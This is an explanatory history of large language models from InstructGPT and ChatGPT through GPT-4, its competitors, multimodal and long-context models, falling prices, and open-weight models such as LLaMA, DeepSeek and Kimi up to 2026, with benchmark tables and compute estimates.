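RLHF lowered scores on several benchmarks, a drop the group called an "alignment tax". The first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP, on the common-sense test HellaSwag and on French-to-English translation. The group reduced the drop by also training the model to predict the next token in GPT-3's pretraining text during the third step. With this change InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still trailed on DROP, translation and the second version of SQuAD. Contractors liked the responses about as much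 as they had before the change.

This training took little compute. For the largest model, the first step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the third took 60, together less than 2% of the compute OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, this kind of training was a better investment than training a larger model.

InstructGPT still had faults. It was no less biased than GPT-3, and it produced less toxic text only when the prompt asked it to be respectful. It usually carried out harmful instructions. It also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, for example, it offered several theories. It hedged on simple questions, possibly because the contractors had been told to reward humility.

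### From GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT

OpenAI built ChatGPT by fine-tuning a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which descended from code-davinci-002. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that it started from the same language model as InstructGPT and was trained similarly, with some conversational data added. The InstructGPT models in Ouyang and colleagues' paper started from GPT-3, so Fedus was presumably referring to later ones. Human raters judged ChatGPT's responses as they had InstructGPT's, but also considered how it behaved in conversation. It was supposed to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, say that it was an AI system and refuse some requests.

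ChatGPT also nearly went unreleased. OpenAI had begun the project in early 2022, partly because conversations would supply constant feedback for training. Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that testers were unsure what to talk to it about, and OpenAI switched for a while to chatbots for experts in particular fields. It lacked the data to train those well and returned to the general chatbot. The growing popularity of image generators such as Stable Diffusion also contributed to this change of mind, according to Forbes (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview that anyone could use for free.

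### Why ChatGPT succeeded

The base model alone can't explain ChatGPT's success. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that developers had for almost a year been able to use the same basic models through the company's API, its paid interface for software. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that ChatGPT's scores on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of the earlier models. A strong base model may still have been necessary. BlenderBot 3 also had 175 billion parameters and a free chat page, but it was built on OPT, which only roughly matched the original GPT-3.

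The evidence for RLHF is stronger, because Ouyang and colleagues had shown that people strongly preferred its results. But InstructGPT had been on the API since January 2022 without attracting much public attention. The new part of ChatGPT's training was the conversational data, which Fedus said had a large positive effect. OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates this effect.

The chat interface made the model easier to use because people could correct a misunderstanding in their next message instead of rewriting the prompt. Schulman and Leike both thought this mattered. But a chat window alone clearly didn't make a chatbot popular. BlenderBot 3 had one, and according to The Verge (2024), a chatbot that OpenAI demonstrated at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 attracted almost no interest.

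Free access was probably necessary for such rapid growth, because few people outside software development would have paid to try an API. But Meta's two demos were also free. Timing is a weak explanation too, because Meta released BlenderBot 3 less than four months before ChatGPT and Galactica only two weeks before. Image generators may have made the public more curious about AI by then, but that would have helped Galactica too.

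ChatGPT also had the faults that had caused Galactica to fail. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reported that on the day of ChatGPT's release, a user got it to write about the health benefits of crushed glass. But OpenAI had warned of such errors in its announcement, and it offered a general assistant, whereas Meta had advertised Galactica as a tool for scientific work. People could enjoy a poem or a recipe from ChatGPT without relying on it to be accurate.

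ChatGPT most likely became popular because it was the first widely available system to offer a model this helpful in a free chat window. Developers already had well-trained models, and the public had already had free chatbots. The evidence doesn't show how much the model and the free chat window each contributed, and Leike said that the team did not understand what was driving ChatGPT's popularity.

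### What OpenAI expected, and how usage grew

Before the launch, OpenAI had shared a prototype with about 50 friends and family members. Fedus told The Verge that about 10% of them used it every day, which the team later saw as a sign of lasting appeal. Fedus also told Heaven that the private test had given the team confidence. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that he had not known whether the release would work, and told Forbes that none of the staff had been "that enamored by it".

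OpenAI staff bet on how many users ChatGPT would have in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to The Atlantic (quoted in Willison, 2023). Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the attention it received. Schulman had expected ChatGPT to gain a following, but not to become mainstream.

Brockman announced on Twitter that ChatGPT had passed a million users within five days. The figures for the next two months are less certain. The New York Times reported more than 30 million users and about 5 million visits a day, citing two people who knew the company's numbers. Analysts at the bank UBS made a more famous estimate of 100 million monthly users in January 2023. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, trusted the lower figure more because the higher one relied on Similarweb, which estimates web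 traffic partly from browser extensions.

By November 2023 ChatGPT had 100 million users a week, according to VentureBeat's article on Galactica. Two years later, Willison put the number of users at 800 million.

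## GPT-4, its closed competitors and multimodal models, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. The model accepted images and text but answered only in text. It was far more capable than GPT-3.5, and almost a year passed before a competitor matched it on most tests.

### What OpenAI published and what it withheld

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer pretrained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with RLHF, which is also true of ChatGPT. The report gives test results and shows that OpenAI predicted the model's final loss from much smaller runs. But OpenAI withheld the hardware and the training method, as well as three details it had given in the GPT-3 paper: the number of layers, the mix of training text and the compute. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came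 from scale, data or technique.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| LSAT, for law school admission (120 to 180) | 149 | 163 |
| GRE quantitative (130 to 170) | 147 | 163 |
| AP Calculus BC (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |
| LeetCode programming problems, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
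| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| GSM8K | 57.1% | 92.0% |

The gains were large but uneven. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on three exams that involve essays, and it remained poor at contest mathematics and hard programming problems. The GSM8K comparison favors GPT-4, because it used chain-of-thought prompting and its pretraining data included part of the benchmark's training set. People who compared the two models' answers to 5,214 user prompts preferred GPT-4's 70% of the time.

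Most of GPT-4's exam ability came from pretraining. The base model did about as well on multiple-choice exam questions as the finished one. RLHF made GPT-4 better at rejecting popular misconceptions, but it also made its confidence a worse guide to whether an answer was right.

### The bar exam percentile

GPT-4's most widely reported result was a bar exam score in the top 10% of test takers. The exam's administrators don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI didn't document how it calculated this one. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, found that the figure matched a chart for the February Illinois exam. Most February candidates have already failed the exam in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates.

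Martínez recalculated GPT-4's percentile against other groups of candidates. It was at about the 68th percentile of July candidates and the 62nd of first-time candidates. Among people who passed, it was slightly below the median overall and at about the 15th percentile on the essays. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers had graded the essays. The original researchers reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* First-time candidates seem the fairest comparison, so "better than most" is a safer summary than "top 10%". The 85-point gain over GPT-3.5 is the same whichever group is used.

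### How competitors drew level

OpenAI's main closed competitors were Google and Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021. The benchmark scores below come from the developers' own reports, and the index scores come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Date | MMLU | Prompt used for MMLU | HumanEval | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4% | 5 examples | 67.0% | 125.8 |
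| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 78.5% | 5 examples, chain of thought | 70.0% | 119.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 83.7% | 5 examples | 74.4% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 86.8% | 5 examples | 84.9% | 126.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 88.7% | No examples, chain of thought | 90.2% | 128.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 85.9% | 5 examples | 84.1% | 132.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 88.7% | 5 examples | 92.0% | 130.0 |

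Anthropic's Claude 2 beat GPT-4's published score on short programming problems, but on the index it was barely ahead of GPT-3.5. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra came closer to GPT-4, though how close depended on the prompt. Google's report, *Gemini* (2023), gives it an MMLU score of 90.0%. Google had the model write 32 chains of thought for each question and used their shared answer if enough of them agreed. Otherwise Google used the single answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable token.

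Comparing Gemini's 90.0% on MMLU with GPT-4's usual 86.4% is unfair because the two scores were obtained with different methods. When Google ran GPT-4 with the method used for Gemini's 90.0%, it scored 87.3%, still behind Gemini. With five examples and no chain of thought, Gemini scored 83.7%, behind GPT-4's 86.4%. On GSM8K, Google compared Gemini's majority vote over 32 answers (94.4%) with a single answer from GPT-4 (92.0%).

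Training data could distort scores as well. Gemini Ultra scored 87.8% on HellaSwag, against 95.3% for GPT-4. After Google trained it for another hundred steps on web pages related to the benchmark's training set, it scored 96.0% with one example in the prompt.

Willison (2024) noted in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* that Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, was the first model to consistently beat GPT-4's published scores. But those scores were a year old, and Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* notes in a footnote that researchers had reported higher ones for GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version. Opus is better described as level with GPT-4 Turbo than ahead of it. In Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June, GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on the MATH test by 72.6% to 60.1% and on HumanEval by 87.1% to 84.9%, while Opus was slightly ahead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level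 science questions.

By June 2024 there was no clear leader. With the same kind of prompt for both, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on GPQA (59.4% to 53.6%) but lost on MATH (71.1% to 76.6%). The index is too imprecise to rank the leading models, with a confidence interval of 125 to 134 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Why a year was enough

Some of the reasons are documented. Researchers had already published the transformer, the scaling laws, Chinchilla's correction to them, and the RLHF method, and OpenAI's description of GPT-4 suggested no departure from any of these. Google also made its models more efficient. In February 2024, Pichai and Hassabis reported in *Our next-generation model* that the mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro performed about as well as Gemini 1.0 Ultra with less compute. They credited changes that included a mixture-of-experts design.

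Anthropic said it trained Claude 3 on public web pages, data from other companies and paid contractors, and data it generated itself, using processors rented from Amazon and Google. It also said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet represented less than a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that accounts for better algorithms as well as more computation. The improvement over Claude 3 Opus therefore did not come from a much larger training run.

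Neither company published its training compute, so outsiders can only infer how much of their progress came from matching GPT-4's scale. Researchers who moved between laboratories presumably took know-how with them, and GPT-4 showed investors and rivals what a larger training run could achieve. The year between releases may also understate OpenAI's lead, because most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, eighteen months before its release, whereas Claude 3's ended about seven months before its own. The most likely explanation for how rivals caught up is that a well-funded laboratory could work out for itself any secrets GPT-4 depended on.

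### How an image becomes input

A transformer processes a sequence of vectors, and the vectors don't have to come from words. The simplest way to feed it an image goes as follows:

1. The software cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 × 14, gives a grid of 16 × 16, or 256 patches.
2. It writes out the red, green and blue values of each patch as a list. Here each list has 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers.
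3. A learned matrix turns each list into a vector of the same length as a word token's vector, and the model receives information about the patch's position.
4. The 256 vectors take their place in the sequence, before, after or between the text tokens. Attention then relates patches to words as it relates words to each other.

Developers have combined images with language models in two ways. In the first, they take a finished language model and attach an image encoder, a network already trained to recognise what pictures contain. A small connecting layer converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use, and further training on images and text teaches the two to work together. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant approach. It needs less training because it reuses existing models. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal,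 as *Omni-Persona* (2026) describes it, leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and adds small modules to handle images and sound, so the model's ability with text stays the same.

The second way is to train one network on text and other media together. Google described Gemini as natively multimodal. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes GPT-4o as a single network that was trained on text, images and audio and can produce all three. OpenAI didn't disclose how GPT-4 handled images. The two approaches can overlap, since some researchers train the main network from scratch but give it images through a ready-made encoder.

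Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT's voice mode used one model to transcribe the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to write a reply, and a third model to read it aloud. With GPT-4 this took 5.4 seconds on average, and the transcript left out tone of voice, background noise and who was speaking. GPT-4o used a single network that took in the sound directly and responded in 0.32 seconds on average.

### Whether images improved reasoning in text

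Some researchers hoped that images would also make models better at tasks without images. Tong, Fan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), as Bisk and colleagues did in 2020, that text leaves out much of the world, particularly its physics and geometry.

GPT-4's exam results gave little evidence that adding vision improved its reasoning. OpenAI also listed scores for a version without vision, and 25 of the 34 were identical to the full model's. The full model scored higher on seven of the others, including the GRE quantitative test (163 to 157), and lower on two. Those seven higher scores don't show better reasoning, because some exam questions contain pictures that a model without vision can't process.

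The best test so far isolates the effect of the images. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained pairs of models at six sizes on up to 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text. One model in each pair received the real images, while the other received the same text in the same order with blank placeholders in place of the image patches. Their losses on ordinary text never differed by more than about 0.13%, and the average difference was almost exactly zero. Their average scores on 15 language benchmarks were also nearly the same.

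Images helped with some spatial problems described entirely in words. In the largest model, the gains were most consistent for locating objects, navigating and planning a series of moves, and less so for geometry and physical common sense.

Tong and colleagues got a similar result with a different design. When they added video to 520 billion tokens of text, the model predicted ordinary text as well as before, or slightly better. Adding captioned images made its predictions slightly worse, probably because captions are unlike ordinary writing. Images also take up compute. In the earlier experiments by Wu and colleagues, a model trained on 10 to 30 multimodal tokens for every 100 text tokens needed an estimated 5 to 17% more compute to reach the same loss on text.

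Evidence that text improves visual ability is easier to find. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) kept the amount of visual data fixed and added up to 200 billion tokens of text, and the models became better at both understanding and generating images. All these models were much smaller than GPT-4o or Gemini, so a benefit to reasoning from visual data might still appear at larger scale. The evidence so far suggests that multimodal training gave language models new kinds of input and a modest advantage on spatial tasks, but did not improve their reasoning in general.

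### A million tokens of context

The context window is the amount of text or other input that a model can process at once. GPT-3's held 2,048 tokens and Gemini 1.0's held about 32,000. By March 2024, GPT-4 Turbo had a window of 128,000 tokens and Claude 3 had one of 200,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google announced in February 2024, could process a million tokens, although at first only selected developers had access to more than 128,000. A million tokens is enough for about 700,000 words, 11 hours of audio or an hour of video.

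With standard attention, a context window 30 times as long requires about 900 times as many comparisons between tokens. Pichai and Hassabis attributed the longer window only to "a series of machine learning innovations".

Google's main test is called "needle in a haystack". The tester hides a short statement in a very long text, asks the model a question that only the statement answers, and repeats this with different lengths and positions. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the statement 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens. Claude 3 Opus found it 98.3% of the time at 200,000 tokens.

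A high score shows that the model can find information anywhere in its input, which earlier models often couldn't do reliably. But finding one out-of-place sentence is much easier than combining facts from many chapters. Google had tested Gemini 1.0 in a more informative way, by measuring how well it predicted each part of long documents. Its loss kept falling up to the 32,000th token, so it was evidently using the earlier text.

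Google tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Given a grammar manual in its prompt, the model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. It is very unlikely to have learned much Kalamang in pretraining, so the result is unusually good evidence that a model can learn from its prompt rather than just recognise a familiar task.

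### Falling prices and an apparent plateau

Developers charge for API use by the token, and they usually charge more for tokens the model generates. These are list prices in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Date | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, standard version | March 2023 | 30 | 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | March 2024 | 10 | 30 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 15 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | June 2024 | 5 | 15 |
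| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The input price of a model at least as good as GPT-4 fell tenfold in fifteen months, from $30 to $3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a fifth as much as Claude 3 Opus, which was released less than four months earlier. Willison (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, thought the newer model was probably the best available. The fall in price was 200-fold if GPT-4o mini is as good as GPT-4. Its index score of 127.0 suggests that it is, but the margin of error is wide, and small models often do better on benchmarks than in varied use. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to what the models cost to run.

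Observers could easily mistake the release of cheaper models for a lack of progress. The best score on Epoch AI's list rose by seven points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by less than one point from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus. Scores on familiar benchmarks had little room to rise. GPT-4 had already scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, and Opus scored 95.4%. In July 2024 Willison wondered whether the next generation of models would be much better, but he thought it was hard to tell because the people who might know worked for companies whose valuations depended on the answer.

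Models still improved on harder tests. The best score on GPQA rose from GPT-4's 35.7% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 59.4%. In Anthropic's test of fixing bugs and adding features in real software projects, the success rate rose from 38% with Claude 3 Opus to 64% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI later estimated that growth in the best index scores had sped up by 90% in April 2024, three months before Willison's post. The exact month is uncertain, and much of the faster growth came from reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI released that September.

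## Open-weight models from LLaMA to DeepSeek and Qwen, 2023 to 2026

OPT and BLOOM let outsiders study large models, but few people would have chosen either over a closed model. That began to change in February 2023, less than three weeks before GPT-4 came out, when Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters.

### LLaMA and its cheap copies

Meta cared more about the cost of running the models than of training them, so it trained the smaller ones well past Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

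Meta trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. The smallest model got about 150 tokens per parameter and the largest only 21, so the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA followed Chinchilla's rule quite closely. The rule would have called for 18 billion parameters and about 370 billion tokens with the compute used to train the smallest model. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected formula gives a loss of 2.09 for Meta's choice and 2.07 for the rule's. Meta thus accepted a slightly higher loss for a model that costs a little over a third as much to run as the 18-billion-parameter one.

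LLaMA-13B had a thirteenth of GPT-3's parameters and used a quarter of its training compute. It beat GPT-3 on five of seven common-sense tests. Most of the margins were small, such as 79.2% to 78.9% on HellaSwag, but on yes/no questions it scored 78.1% to GPT-3's 60.5%. It may have been worse at recalling facts. With 64 examples in the prompt, it scored 64.0% on TriviaQA, compared with 71.2% for GPT-3, though the two may have been tested on different questions. LLaMA-13B ran on a single V100 processor, while GPT-3 needed at least eleven.

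Meta gave LLaMA's parameters only to approved researchers, and *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) notes that the licence ruled out commercial use. About a week after the release, someone posted them online for anyone to download. In March 2023 a Stanford group released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and responses that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had written. The data cost less than $500 and the fine-tuning less than $100. In the group's own small blind comparison, people preferred Alpaca's answers about as often as those of text-davinci-003. Others soon trained similar models on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

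Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested such copies in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Crowd workers rated about 70% of their best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the copies barely improved on the base model in tests of factual knowledge and programming. Using a stronger base model improved the results, but adding more imitation data didn't. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style, and raters who didn't check the facts gave them higher ratings for it. Imitation did work for a narrow skill that the training data covered closely.

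### Llama 2 to Llama 3.1

This table lists the main open-weight releases up to early 2026. The compute figures for LLaMA and Llama 3.1 are 6ND estimates. The other compute figures and the index scores come from Epoch AI, whose compute estimate for Mixtral is especially rough.

| Model | Developer | Date | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
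| LLaMA-65B | Meta | February 2023 | 65 | 65 | 5.5 × 10²³ | – |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | July 2023 | 70 | 70 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 113.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral | September 2023 | 7 | 7 | – | 111.4 |
| Qwen-14B | Alibaba | September 2023 | 14 | 14 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 112.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral | April 2024 | 141 | 39 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 121.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 405 | 405 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | – |
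| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 1,000 | 32 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Llama 2's licence mattered more than its design. Meta allowed commercial use by any company with fewer than 700 million monthly users, and released chat versions trained with RLHF. The French company Mistral, whose founders included two of the LLaMA researchers, put almost no conditions on the use of Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B saved memory by sharing keys and values among groups of attention heads, and it scored nearly as high on the index as Llama 2 70B. In December 2023 Mistral released the first Mixtral, a mixture of experts that used 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token.

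The Chinese company Alibaba mainly increased the amount of training data for its Qwen models. Epoch AI's compute estimates imply that Alibaba trained its 14-billion-parameter model on about 3 trillion tokens in September 2023 and its successor on about 18 trillion a year later, or more than 1,200 tokens per parameter. Other developers also used more data. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022, and by August 2025 recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

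Llama 3.1 405B was a very large dense model. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 per parameter, and presented it as a rival to GPT-4o. Meta also changed the licence so that developers could use the model's output to train other models.

### The design of DeepSeek-V3

Five months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a model that did better on most tests with far less compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes three main savings.

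One saving was in the memory that attention needs. While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of every earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads, each with keys and values of 128 numbers, so standard attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek trained the network to compress the keys and values into 512 numbers from which it can reconstruct them, plus 64 more for the token's position. At two bytes per number, a passage of 100,000 tokens takes up about 7 gigabytes instead of 400 across the model's 61 layers. The saving was smaller compared with models like Mistral's, whose heads already shared keys and values.

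DeepSeek also changed how the router chooses experts. Nearly every layer has 256 experts to choose from, of which each token uses eight, plus one that every token uses. If the router keeps picking the same few, the others learn little and the processors that hold them sit idle. Developers had usually added a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model's predictions worse. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bonus instead:

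1. The router scores the experts for a token, adds each one's bonus and picks the eight highest totals.
2. The layer combines the outputs of those eight using the original scores, so the bonus affects which experts run but not how much weight they get.
3. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of each overused expert by 0.001 and raises that of each underused one by the same amount.

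DeepSeek tested this against the usual penalty, using a model with 229 billion parameters. Replacing the penalty raised the HumanEval score from 40.2% to 46.3% and the GSM8K score from 70.7% to 74.5%, but lowered the MMLU score by about a point. The final model kept only a tiny penalty.

The third saving came from using 8-bit arithmetic, which in theory runs twice as fast as the usual 16-bit arithmetic. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so a single very large value can force the software to scale all the others down until they round to zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled numbers in small blocks, such as 128 at a time, so that an outlier affected only its own block. It also regularly moved running totals to 32-bit precision and kept attention and the router at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

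### What 5.6 million dollars paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 processors, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for China because of American export rules. The cost figure is the number of processor-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context window to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
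| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek wrote that this figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and trial runs. It counts only processor-hours, so it also leaves out salaries, data and the price of the machines. Part of V3's post-training data came from one of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, and the cost of developing that model is presumably missing too. The figure is useful for comparing training runs, but it doesn't show what a company would have to spend to build such a model from scratch.

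The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B looks like this:

- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Meta reported that training Llama took 30.8 million H100 hours, more than eleven times the GPU hours DeepSeek used. At the rental rate DeepSeek assumed, that would cost about $62 million.

In DeepSeek's tests of the two base models, V3 scored higher than Llama on MMLU (87.1% to 84.4%), MATH (61.6% to 49.0%) and HumanEval (65.2% to 54.9%), but lower on RACE-h (51.3% to 56.8%). Llama was slightly better at predicting a varied collection of text, at 0.542 bits per byte to V3's 0.548. V3's large lead in mathematics and code is therefore probably due in large part to its training data, since DeepSeek had increased the share of both. But V3 nearly matched Llama at predicting text with an eleventh of the compute,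 which was a real gain in efficiency. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by only about a factor of two, it can't explain the whole gain.

The finished V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU and 59.1% on GPQA, within half a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores from six months earlier.

### DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen in 2026

DeepSeek followed V3 with the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of V4, which has a context window of a million tokens, in April 2026 and V4.1-Flash in September. V4.1-Flash can process images and comes with the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, according to Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (2026).

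The largest open-weight models now come from Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters, in October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot scheduled K3.1 Pro's parameters for release on 4 November. Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, three days after K3's release, according to the investor Tunguz.

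Most of these models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, 16 billion out of 552 billion for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 40 billion out of 743 billion for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. By contrast, the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists Mistral Medium 3.5 as a dense model, meaning it uses all of its 128 billion parameters at once.

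### How far open models lag

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models range from about two months to eight, depending mostly on the tests. Using its capability index, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model so far for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open model as level if it won in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months, or 8 index points. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

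The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It chose nine benchmarks in advance, two of them not public, and fitted a statistical model in which the chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the AI model's ability and the task's difficulty. Every 200 points on CAISI's ability scale triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek has a 50% chance.

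On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI's results help explain the difference. V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a well-known mathematics test, but they scored 44% and 78% on CAISI's unpublished test of translating software between programming languages. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, and Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private ones. Users notice a similar gap, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, which describes them as less robust with long contexts, so that an agent has to be restarted more often.

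In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models that were four to seven months older. Earlier tests had found a lag of six to ten months. A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. In a joint assessment by the two institutes that month, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

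The gap also looks large on unfamiliar work. *K2-Horizon* includes a test of finding errors in research papers. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the errors, and GLM-5.3, the best open model tested, found 51.5%. Six open models together found fewer than GPT-6 Astra did alone. For demanding work, the gap is probably closer to eight months than two, and it may be longer because closed laboratories don't release all of their strongest models.

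### Why they lag

Chinese developers often have fewer and weaker chips than their American rivals. DeepSeek had to set aside 20 of the 132 processing units in each H800 chip to move data. Epoch AI roughly estimates GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten times that of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Yet K2.5 came within two index points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. A shortage of compute evidently didn't stop Moonshot from reaching that level, though it may well have delayed it. A follower needs fewer resources than a leader because it already knows what is possible and can skip some failed experiments.

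How much compute matters seems to depend on the task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results from thousands of open-weight models and estimated the best score achievable with a given amount of pretraining compute. That score hardly changed from one period to the next on four of six benchmarks, including tests of general and scientific knowledge, but it kept rising in mathematics. Better training methods can apparently make up for less compute in mathematics, but much less so in knowledge.

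Training recipes can still be improved a lot. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the American company Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model at predicting private code and new research papers, using between 1/48 and 1/45 of the compute. Magic prioritized programming and AI research over subjects such as local news, so the gain may not extend to everything a general model needs. But if recipes can differ this much, chips alone can't explain the lag.

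Developers can also train on the output of closed models, which is called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of doing this without permission. Gudibande and colleagues' result suggests that training on a few thousand copied answers achieves little. Distillation works better when the copied text contains full reasoning and the base model is already strong, as when DeepSeek used R1's solutions to improve V3. Distillation better explains why open models' lag behind closed ones is short than why it exists, though a developer who relies on distillation can't start until the closed model is available.

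None of this explains why Meta, which had plenty of chips, was also behind. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with more compute than Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, and it came out sixteen months later. Open-weight models may lag partly because companies that are already behind are more likely to release their weights. A company with the best model can charge for access, so it has little reason to give the model away, while a company that is behind can use free downloads to win users.

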